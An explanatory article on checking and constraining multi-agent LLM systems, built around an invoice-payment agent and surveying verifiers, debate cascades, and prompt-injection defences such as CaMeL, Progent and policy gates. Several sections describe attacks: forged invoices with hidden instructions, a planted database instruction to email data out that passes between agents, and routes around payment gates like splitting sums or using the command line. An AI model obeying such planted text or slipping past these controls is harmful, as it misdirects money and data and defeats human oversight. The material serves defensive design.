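Here, p is the chance that a step is right before the check. On the left, c is the share of wrong steps that the checker catches, and r is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. On the right, f is the share of correct steps that the checker flags by mistake, and b is the share of those false alarms that lead the agent to break something.

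The condition is harder to meet with a better agent, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct work to damage. The table shows the effect over 1,000 steps. The checker catches 20% of errors and the agent repairs three-quarters of those, as Dastidar measured in one test. The false-alarm figures are invented: the checker flags 1% of correct steps, and the agent spoils all of them.

| Correct steps before the check | Errors repaired | Correct steps broken |
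|---|---|---|
| 800 | 30 | 8 |
| 950 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 990 | 1.5 | 9.9 |

The same checker helps a mediocre agent and harms a good one. A company that upgrades its model should therefore test its reviewer again.

It can also reduce b by changing what happens after an alarm. If the agent rewrites its work every time, a false alarm can destroy a correct result, whereas if it stops and asks the bookkeeper, a false alarm delays the work by a few minutes.

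### Verification failures in seven frameworks

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev but not AutoGPT or CrewAI. From 150 traces, they identified 14 ways such systems fail and sorted them into three groups. Problems in system design, such as unclear roles or missing constraints, accounted for 44.2% of the failures, misunderstandings between agents for 32.3%, and poor verification for 23.5%.

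The verification group has three parts. Agents ended the task too early in 6.2% of failures, checked the result incompletely or not at all in 8.2%, and checked it but reached the wrong verdict in 9.1%. Adding a reviewer deals with missing checks, but it may also produce more mistaken ones.

Cemri and colleagues also gave some of the systems clearer prompts and rearranged their agents. Results improved, but many failures remained.

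The labels are less certain than they look, because the raters' high agreement (kappa = 0.88) was measured on only 15 traces labelled by three people. The frequencies also depend on the tasks and frameworks that the researchers chose. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites the study for the claim that such systems fail "in production" at rates between 41% and 87%, but it also describes the study's traces as coming from coding, maths and general-purpose tasks. A company's own failure rate could be much lower or higher.

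*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same list of failures to compare successful and failed runs by agents that investigate the causes of problems. Incorrect verification separated the two groups more clearly than any other failure.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
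| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap comes from how incorrect verification is defined. If an agent approves its own wrong answer and stops, the run counts both as a failure and as a case of incorrect verification. The figures show that these agents often approved wrong work, but they don't prove that a better check would have prevented the failures.

A reviewer also gets little help from error messages. In Ma and colleagues' tests of multi-agent systems, 75% of failures were silent. The researchers asked three other models to classify the failures, and the models sometimes disagreed even though they had the systems' final responses and the correct answers. A reviewer in a live system has a harder task because it doesn't have the correct answer.

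### How a mistake becomes a consensus

When several agents read each other's output, a single error can look well supported. In the invoice crew, the ledger clerk may copy the wrong account number from the reader's summary into a note, and the payments officer may copy it from the note into a payment request. A reviewer then sees three documents that agree only because they all repeat one misreading. Engineers call the spread of an error from agent to agent a cascade.

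*From Spark to Fire* (2026) formally defines this outcome. It starts with one false claim and tracks S(t), the extent to which the agents have adopted the claim by round t. The system has reached false consensus when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. The duration requirement excludes cases in which the agents briefly accept an error and then drop it.

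Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how often groups of agents correct their mistakes and how often they conform. They ran 7,300 tasks as debates, in which several agents answered a question, read each other's answers and could then revise their own. The agents used open models ranging in size from LLaMA-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. For six of the eight datasets, the researchers compared the majority's first answer with the group's final one. The table gives percentages of all debates. In the remaining debates, the majority was right at the start and stayed right.

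| Type of question | Wrong majority stayed wrong | Wrong majority corrected | Right majority lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 50.3 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Multi-step facts (HotpotQA) | 33.8 | 24.9 | 4.8 |
| Multi-step facts (MuSiQue) | 62.7 | 16.3 | 1.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 32.5 | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 36.6 | 56.2 | 0.4 |
| Ethical judgments | 26.3 | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| All six | 40.6 | 20.7 | 3.6 |

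On five of the six datasets, debate corrected more answers than it made wrong, so it met the condition for a useful check. On the sixth, which tested ethical judgments, it made more answers wrong than it corrected, and the share of groups with the right answer fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. Even where debate helped, it may not have been the best use of the extra computing, because the same models might also have corrected some answers by working longer on their own.

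The table also shows that the first majority strongly influenced the outcome. Wrong majorities stayed wrong about twice as often as they recovered. A correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to in 13.5%. On ethical judgments, the figures were 1.9% and 28.8%.

Groups recovered in 56.2% of the debates on medical questions, but a correct minority changed the outcome in only 0.4%, so most of the recoveries cannot have come from a correct agent persuading the others. Pitre and colleagues observe that the medical discussions relied more on evidence, which may explain the difference.

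### Evidence helped more than additional agents

The researchers also compared setups that differed in only one respect. Letting the agents retrieve documents reduced the failure rate on the two multi-step datasets from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly change the failure rate. With seven agents, reasoning errors were less common, but groups more often overruled a correct minority. A hierarchy stopped agents from switching back and forth between answers but didn't reduce failures overall, and explicit roles had no detectable effect.

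This casts some doubt on CrewAI's design, which centers on roles and an optional manager. But Pitre and colleagues did not test CrewAI, and their agents mostly exchanged arguments about test questions. Roles may be more useful when agents have different tools or permissions.

Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% included at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates (35% in both), but agents kept to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a debate that ends wrongly has almost by definition failed to recover. Still, the equal rates of reasoning errors suggest that avoiding the first mistake matters less than correcting it.

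Agents' own confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since it rose during debates even when their answers were wrong. A language model judging the debates from outside was asked to predict, one round ahead, whether a group would agree too early. It was right in about 53% of debates, while never giving a warning would have been right in about 56%. A small statistical model reached 66% without reading the messages, using signals such as disagreement, changes of answer and confidence.

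When adding a reviewer agent improves results, the improvement may come from extra information rather than from the review. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov repeat a warning by Ao and colleagues that adding an agent usually also adds tool calls, longer transcripts or further documents. For example, if the reviewer has web access, the web search may explain the improvement.

To separate the two effects, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same prompt template and tools in five arrangements of agents and had it forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with web search off. When agents criticised each other's forecasts, they could abandon a minority view, and in a pipeline the later agents did not check the evidence that earlier ones had passed on. These examples illustrate the problem but do not measure how often it occurs. With only 100 markets, no difference in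 score between two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### A check that looks at the result

Dastidar studied a different approach, in which the checker examines what the agent has produced instead of its account of the work. The system was Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, and the study comes from the company that sells it. For spreadsheets, its verification loop works as follows:

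1. **Execute.** Claude Opus 4.6 edits a spreadsheet and saves it.
2. **Observe.** The server recalculates every formula with LibreOffice, an ordinary office program, and separate code reads the resulting values from the file.
3. **Compare.** A small model trained for this purpose compares the values with the user's request.
4. **Correct.** If they don't match, Claude makes a targeted repair and the system observes the result again, for at most two rounds.

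The second step gives the agent information it did not have. Claude writes formulas with software that doesn't calculate them, so a formula can look right and still produce the wrong value. Recalculating the file reveals errors that rereading the formula would not.

The loop ran on 397 of 400 spreadsheet tasks:

| Verifier's decision | Spreadsheet was correct | Spreadsheet was wrong |
|---|---|---|
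| Confirmed | 357 | 32 |
| Flagged | 0 | 8, of which the agent repaired 6 |

The verifier never raised a false alarm, so the loop met the condition easily. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 1%, about the highest rate consistent with the data, the loop would break fewer than four correct spreadsheets while repairing six. But the agent changed its output and entered a second round on 26 tasks, although the verifier raised only eight flags, so the table may not show every effect of the loop.

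The loop added only 1.5 percentage points. Leni completed 91.25% of the tasks, compared with 80.25% for Claude on its own in the benchmark's public ranking, but better prompts and supporting software accounted for 9.5 of those 11 points. The verifier missed 32 of 40 errors even though it had the recalculated values, so most of the difficulty lay in the comparison. Catching those 32 errors as well would raise the score by up to eight points.

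Dastidar then used Claude instead of the small model for the comparison, and the number of repaired spreadsheets fell from six to two. This fits the view that a model tends to rate its own work too highly, but each version ran only once, and a difference of four tasks could be chance. The small model also had special training. To tell whether independence or training made the difference, the company would need to test a large model from another provider, which it has not done.

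### What a model can catch without outside evidence

Some errors are visible in the question itself. Leni was also tested on BullshitBench, a set of 100 professional-sounding questions that each contain a made-up premise, such as a method that does not exist. The system had to break each question into claims, judge every claim and reject the question if one was invented. Correct rejections rose from 87% to 97% with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the answers, and from 91% to 98% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

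A small trained model judged the claims in these runs. When a general model did this instead, the rate fell by four or five points, so part of the improvement remained even with the model judging by itself. Dastidar found that failed answers often already expressed a doubt in a caveat. The model had partly detected the problem, and the procedure made it act on that.

The company tested Leni on 100 difficult but legitimate questions, because a reviewer can catch false premises simply by rejecting many premises. Leni rejected none of the questions, but the test would have been harder if they had imitated the style of the fabricated ones.

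A procedure like this could help a payment agent notice that an invoice mentions a nonexistent tax, but not that Northgate's account number is wrong, because nothing in the number looks invented. Dastidar cites 2024 work by Huang and colleagues, which found that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside information and that simple self-criticism can make their answers worse.

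### Why asking "are you sure?" is a weak check

When somebody asks an agent whether it has paid an invoice, the model writes its answer from the history in its prompt. If that history contains an invented bank confirmation, the model will probably answer yes whether or not the invoice was paid. The bank's list of transactions shows a payment only if there was one.

The strength of an approval depends on how much more often the checker approves right work than wrong work:

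strength of approval = chance of approving right work ÷ chance of approving wrong work

A value of 1 means that approval carries no information. Leni's verifier approved all the correct spreadsheets and 80% of the wrong ones, so its value was 1.25 (100% divided by 80%). Every spreadsheet it rejected was wrong, but a user would have learned little from its approval, because 10.1% of all the spreadsheets were wrong and 8.2% of the approved ones were too. If a query to the bank always found payments that existed and wrongly reported 1% of those that did not, its value would be 100.

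Checking a record can reveal some types of error but not others. *From Spark to Fire* separates factuality errors, which are false statements about the world, from faithfulness errors, where an agent attributes something to a document that doesn't support it. If the reader misquotes the invoice, code or a second agent can find the error by checking the invoice, provided it can read the blurred number. But if the ledger is out of date, checking the ledger can't reveal that.

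### Re-checking finished answers

Access to the original records is not enough either. Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, describe a method for improving existing agent frameworks. A language model reads the traces of failed runs and proposes changes. The method keeps the changes that improve the results. The changes it tried included checks at several points in a run, such as auditors that examined every finished answer.

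On AMA-Bench, where agents answer questions about long records of tool use, one auditor compared 120 answers with the raw files and rewrote 82. Five wrong answers became right and nine right answers became wrong. The other 68 rewrites did not change whether the answer was correct. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, another auditor changed 22 answers, improving two and making six worse. Both auditors were dropped from the method.

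Across both tests, the auditors made 7 answers better and 15 worse. These numbers are small, and if improvements and damage had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 13% of the time. The auditors also ran on inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might have done better.

The scoring also penalized caution. In three of the six LoCoMo answers that got worse, the auditor had replaced a correct answer with a hedge. Parashar and colleagues left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, so replying that the answer was uncertain could not earn credit. A company might still prefer a payment agent that sometimes stops unnecessarily to one that never expresses doubt.

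Even with these reservations, an auditor that rewrites two-thirds of the answers is doing more than checking them. To judge an answer about a long record, it has to find the relevant passages and reason through them again, which is much the same task the first agent had. It can make its own mistakes, and its answer then replaces the original. An auditor that looked only at questions about counts and the state of things did better: it corrected six wrong answers and made four correct ones wrong.

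### Checking before a mistake spreads

The method kept only checks that ran earlier in the process. On AMA-Bench, the agent writes notes on the record before it answers any questions. The check compares each note with its source passage before the note enters memory, and during development it repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. That figure counts notes rather than answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the auditor's five repairs and nine breakages.

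Parashar and colleagues have more direct evidence from two other benchmarks, where they switched the checks off and left the other improvements in place.

| Benchmark | Original system | Improved system without its checks | Improved system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraHorizon (grid tasks) | 56.5 | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| LoCoMo | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.1 |

In UltraHorizon, an agent has to discover the hidden rules of an environment. Before the agent adopts a rule, the check replays its logged observations to see whether the rule fits them. On LoCoMo, the check compares claims with the evidence when the system combines its findings. The checks account for roughly half of the improvement in both cases, a much larger share than in Leni's spreadsheet tests. Each result comes from a single search for improvements, and a second search might have found different checks.

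Early checks are easier because they compare one item with one piece of evidence. When the invoice agent saves a note, for example, a check would compare one account number with one scan. An auditor reading the final report a month later would first have to work out which note the agent had relied on.

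## Which checks can be enforced outside the model?

If a payment request and the ledger both hold the account number as data, ordinary code can compare the numbers. The result doesn't depend on how convincing a forged invoice is, because the code never interprets the invoice. The rule or the ledger may still be wrong, but the company can inspect and correct both.

Ng and colleagues argue that agent safety should depend on this kind of code around the model. They say training gives a model tendencies that can fail silently, while a formal rule fails in ways people can see and fix. This is often true, but CrewAI's fail-open hooks show that a rule can also stop working without anyone noticing.

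### Checks on incoming data

The simplest check on an input is format validation. Before the model sees Northgate Paper's invoice, code can confirm that the amount is a positive number, the date is valid and the invoice number follows the supplier's usual pattern. A false account number in the right format would still pass. If the ledger reports how many records it holds, code can also compare that count with the number of records received, which would catch some of the partial results that agents tend to accept.

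If every value carries a provenance label recording its source, code can enforce stricter rules, such as requiring that the account number in a payment came from the ledger. But a model's output is hard to label because the model mixes its sources. When the invoice and the ledger entry are in the same prompt, either may have influenced the account number the model writes, and code can't tell from the number which label it should have.

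In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models to avoid this. A privileged model plans the task and requests actions but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They called it CaMeL, for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". A capability here is a label on a value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, it records where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL would handle the invoice as follows:

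1. **Plan.** The privileged model receives the bookkeeper's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short Python program that reads the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the ledger, pays and saves a note.
2. **Extract.** When the program reaches the invoice, the quarantined model reads the text and returns the amount.
3. **Label.** The interpreter, which is the code that runs the program, labels each value and tracks which values depend on which.
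4. **Decide.** Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy. The policy is an ordinary Python function that allows or denies the call.

Hidden text in a forged invoice cannot add a second payment, because the program is complete before any model reads the invoice. The text can still make the quarantined model return a false amount, and it can influence which branch of the program runs. For instance, if the program skips payment for credit notes, the text could make the invoice look like one. A policy that accepts only account numbers from the ledger would stop the text from redirecting the money.

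CaMeL blocks attacks but fails many ordinary tasks. Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and a set of planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

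Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2 and the policies off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the ordinary runs, and one attack succeeded in 240 completed attempts. With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the ordinary runs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents, but the reruns with the policies on don't support that.

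Even without policies, a program written in advance cannot adapt to unexpected data. If Northgate's invoice refers to a credit note in a separate file, an ordinary agent can open the file. CaMeL can do so only if its program already includes a step for that. The privileged model also needs exact documentation of what each tool returns, because it writes code to handle results it never sees. CaMeL costs more to run because it uses two models and a longer program. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for the median task as with an undefended GPT-4o agent.

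### When untrusted text passes between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

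The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their programs. The coordinator then included its summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the coordinator's messages as instructions from its user, so its privileged model read the planted text and added the email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering. An invoice crew has the same weakness if the reader's summary becomes part of the payments officer's instructions.

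The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and the data it refers to. For example, the instruction might be "pay the supplier the amount provided", with the amount sent separately as a labelled value that the receiving agent's planner does not receive. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool result.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Without a defence, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it, but for that model the benchmark can measure only CaMeL's drawbacks, not its security benefit.

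On a second benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. None of these runs had policies, and adding them would probably reduce completion further.

### What provenance labels miss

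Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak caused by a step the program doesn't take. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the account balance is low. CaMeL labels the flag as secret if the change happens. Otherwise the flag stays unlabelled, even though "yes" now reveals that the balance isn't low. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag, and the policy won't block it because the flag isn't labelled secret.

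They designed a small programming language to rule out such gaps, and used proof-checking software to prove that its labels follow every such dependency. Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking runs when it used GPT-5.2 with label checks on. Across three models, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Both successful attacks were the same case, which closely resembles the invoice task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels correctly marked the payment details as coming from an untrusted file, but the user had asked the agent to use them. Randori's planner can declare in advance that it will trust certain untrusted values, and it had done so here. Without that option, Randori blocked the attack, but with the model Qwen3.7-plus it completed only 30 of 48 ordinary runs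 instead of 36.

A company can reduce this problem by trusting a document for only some of its contents. The invoice agent needs the invoice for the amount but can take the account number from the ledger. The ledger has no account number for a new supplier, so somebody has to confirm the number by other means.

### A policy gate for payments

A policy gate checks each action just before it happens. It needs no labels and no second model, so developers can add one to an existing agent. A gate for the invoice agent could look like this:

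```
LIMITS = {read_document: 20, look_up_supplier: 20,
          pay: 1, save_note: 5}            # calls per run

function gate(call, run):
    try:
        if call.tool not in LIMITS:                    return BLOCK
        if run.count(call.tool) >= LIMITS[call.tool]:  return BLOCK

        if call.tool == pay:
            supplier = ledger.find(call.supplier)
            if supplier is missing:                    return BLOCK
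            if call.account != supplier.account:       return BLOCK
            if call.amount <= 0 or call.amount > 5000: return BLOCK
            if call.invoice not in supplier.open_invoices:
                return BLOCK
            if (call.supplier, call.invoice) in payment_log:
                return BLOCK
            payment_log.add((call.supplier, call.invoice))

        run.add(call.tool)
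        return ALLOW
    on any error:
        return BLOCK
```

The first line lists the allowed tools and how often the agent may use each one. The gate blocks any tool that is not on the list. For payments, it reads the ledger directly, so the comparison is unaffected if the model has the ledger entry wrong. Unlike a CrewAI hook with default settings, it also blocks the call if an error occurs during the check.

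The gate records the invoice before the bank receives the request. If the bank moves the money but its confirmation gets lost, a second attempt fails because the invoice is already in the log. However, if the bank rejected the payment, a person has to clear the entry.

### Two rule systems that researchers have tested

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or ask the model to reconsider, though this last response leaves the decision to the model.

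The researchers tested AgentSpec on 750 requests for risky code covering 25 types of risk, using rules they had written from descriptions of those same types. They report that it caught more than 90% of unsafe runs. In their table, the rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code. That is 79%, or 91% without two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the expected fault. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one in six flags was unnecessary.

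In tests on a simulated household robot, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds.

Writing rules takes longer than running them, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write some. From 75 examples of risky code, o1 produced rules that caught 87% of the remaining cases. Its rules for the robot missed about 29% of the hazards. Once a person has reviewed such rules, ordinary code can enforce them, but they still don't cover risks that the model overlooked.

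Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write a new policy for each task. Code checks every tool call against the rules that forbid something, then against those that allow something, and blocks the call if no rule applies. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy. Suppose A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A program called a solver, which can prove logical statements, tests whether the new policy stays within the old one:

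A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

If it does, the change takes effect automatically. If the new policy would allow any additional call, the change needs approval.

For the invoice, the first policy might allow the agent to read the document, search the ledger and pay Northgate Paper. After the ledger lookup, the model could restrict payments to the account ending in 4471. If a planted instruction then led the model to allow payments to a stranger, the solver would detect the new permission. But the solver checks only whether the agent gains permissions. If the first policy allowed payments to any account, a forged invoice could lead the model to restrict payments to the forger's account, and the solver would accept the change because it only removes permissions.

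Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved all additional permissions to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% with the first policy alone and zero when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of policy changes were requests for more permissions, so the reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

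In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but let through at least 20 of the 629 attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people easily make mistakes writing such policies by hand, and that adversarial tool results may lead the model that updates the policies to loosen them.

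### What a gate lets through

A gate can approve an allowed action with a wrong argument. If the agent misreads 1,840 euros as 1,480, the payment is below the limit and goes to the right account, so the gate in the example allows it. A rule that compares the amount with the purchase order would catch the error, if the company records its orders. The gate also depends on an up-to-date ledger.

Steps that are harmless individually can also do damage together. Suppose the company allows the agent to update supplier details and to pay accounts in the ledger. A forged notice could lead it to change Northgate's account number and then pay the invoice, and both steps would follow the rules. To prevent this, the gate would have to record earlier actions and block payments to accounts that the agent had recently changed. The agent could also get around a limit of 5,000 euros per payment by splitting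 a larger sum over several runs, unless the gate tracked the daily total.

Developers can write such rules for combinations they foresee, but it is much harder to write one for an agent that gradually starts working on the wrong goal. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) studied these failures, including an agent rewriting its goal or doing plausible but unnecessary extra work, and compared several monitors. One was AgentSpec with a basic set of rules against deleting files, sending data out and opening system files. An agent can pursue the wrong goal without doing any of these things.

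A gate on the payment tool also can't stop an agent that reaches the bank another way, such as through the command line.

### Asking for evidence that the work is done

Blocking bad actions doesn't catch required actions that never happened, such as a payment the model only claims to have made. Ng and colleagues therefore also want frameworks to accept a task as complete only when the run contains specific evidence. For the invoice, code would check the bank's transaction list and mark the invoice as paid only if the payment appears there with the right amount and account.

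Few products seem to do this. Ng and colleagues examined the documentation of 12 agent systems and found such a requirement in two, though some of the others may have undocumented checks. The method also works only where someone can specify the evidence in advance, which is easy for a payment and hard for a market analysis.

### Limiting the damage

Since some wrong actions will pass every check, developers also limit what an agent can damage. In their list of an agent's basic components, Qi and colleagues include narrow tool permissions, restricted credentials, isolated environments, budgets and a way to roll back changes. For the invoice agent, these could mean the following:

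- **Sandbox.** The agent runs in a container that can connect only to the ledger and the bank, so it cannot search the bookkeeper's computer for other passwords.
- **Narrow credentials.** The agent's bank login can prepare payments but not release them. Unlike a rule in the framework, this restriction also applies if the agent contacts the bank directly.
- **Delay.** The company holds prepared payments until the evening, so the bookkeeper can cancel a wrong one.
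- **Budgets.** The bank enforces a daily limit, and the framework limits the number of steps and the cost of model calls.

A spending limit makes the worst case easy to calculate:

largest possible loss = daily limit × days until somebody notices

With a daily limit of 5,000 euros and a check every five working days, the company could lose 25,000 euros. Checking every day would reduce this to 5,000 euros without any change to the agent. A lower limit would also reduce the loss, but it would hold up large invoices.

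A dry run exposes an agent's mistakes before they can do harm. Randori rehearses each program with simulated tools and corrects it until it works, then runs the final version once with the real tools. The agent therefore doesn't have to repair its program halfway through a real task, when some actions have already taken effect and a retry might pay a supplier twice. However, a rehearsal with simulated invoices won't reveal that a real invoice is forged.

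### Asking a person

A person can use knowledge that nobody has put into a rule. The bookkeeper may know that Northgate has changed banks, or that the company never ordered that much paper. In the Progent tests, human review stopped the attacks that the automatic settings had missed.

Those reviewers knew they were looking for attacks, but in ordinary work people often trust an agent they have chosen to use. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people in a simulated workplace with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. The nine scenarios included selecting a job candidate and managing email. A hidden note in a résumé, for example, could make the agent recommend the wrong candidate. The attacks targeted what the agent read in five scenarios, its memory in three and its tools in one.

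Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had been confident they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they paid more attention to how the agent worked than to what it produced. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and make the facts easy to check.

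The study does not measure how often people approve a bad payment. It used attacks designed to be hard to see, and many participants had no particular reason to be suspicious. A bookkeeper who sees two different account numbers side by side has a much easier job. But if the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, "Pay Northgate Paper 1,840 euros for invoice 2291", the bookkeeper has no more information than the participants had.

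Habit makes this worse. If the agent requests approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is wrong, the bookkeeper will see a bad request about once every five weeks. After hundreds of correct requests, the bookkeeper could easily stop reading them. A gate can help by approving routine payments automatically and sending the bookkeeper only the exceptions, such as a payment to a new supplier or an unusually large sum.

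When the gate requires a person's approval, it should show the requested account next to the one in the ledger, with the source of each. Code should then send exactly the payment the person approved, so the agent can't change the details afterwards. A July 2026 study found that the approval and stop functions in agent frameworks don't always work, so developers should test them before relying on them.

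### What the checks cost

| Check | Effect on ordinary tasks | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 21.6 points fewer completed in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues | More than 2.7 times as much text to process, and exact documentation of every tool |
| CaMeL's policies | Completion fell from 66.7% to 37.5% in the reruns by Garby and colleagues | A policy for each sensitive tool |
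| AgentSpec | Completion fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the household robot | Milliseconds per check, and rules for each type of risk |
| Progent | Little change, according to Shi and colleagues | Extra model calls, and approval for 6% of policy changes |
| Human approval | None, if the person decides correctly | Waiting time and attention |

The table can't be used to rank the checks because the tasks and models differ. It does suggest that rules for individual actions have smaller drawbacks than strict control over where data can go. But those rules offer less protection, as the attacks that got past Progent show.

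Any strict policy would rule out some of the lost tasks as unsafe. Garby and colleagues describe another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks required data flows "that no secure policy would admit". If a user asks an agent to do whatever a web page says, no check can protect the user from the page without refusing the request. A company that pays most suppliers from a ledger can avoid most of these conflicts, so it would probably lose fewer tasks than the benchmarks suggest.

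### What AutoGPT and CrewAI users can add now

CrewAI users can put the gate in a hook that runs before each tool call, as long as the hook catches its own errors and aborts. They can also write the payment rules into the payment tool itself, so the rules apply even if somebody forgets to register the hook. Setting the tool's failure policy to "raise" stops the crew after a payment error. A guardrail function or the bookkeeper can check the details of a prepared payment before it is sent. A step in a Flow can then look up the payment in the bank's records before marking the invoice as paid.

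On the AutoGPT Platform, users can place condition blocks before the payment to check the account against the ledger and the amount against a limit. They can also restrict the tools AutoPilot can use and try the workflow in a dry run. AutoGPT Classic is a poor choice for handling money because it no longer receives security updates.

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL, which replaces the agent's loop. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and AutoGen, but not with CrewAI or AutoGPT. It also has a proxy version that checks calls to outside tool servers without changes to the agent's code, but calls to tools built into the agent bypass it.

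The bank enforces restricted logins and daily payment limits, so neither framework has to support them. A company can set up both before it connects the agent.
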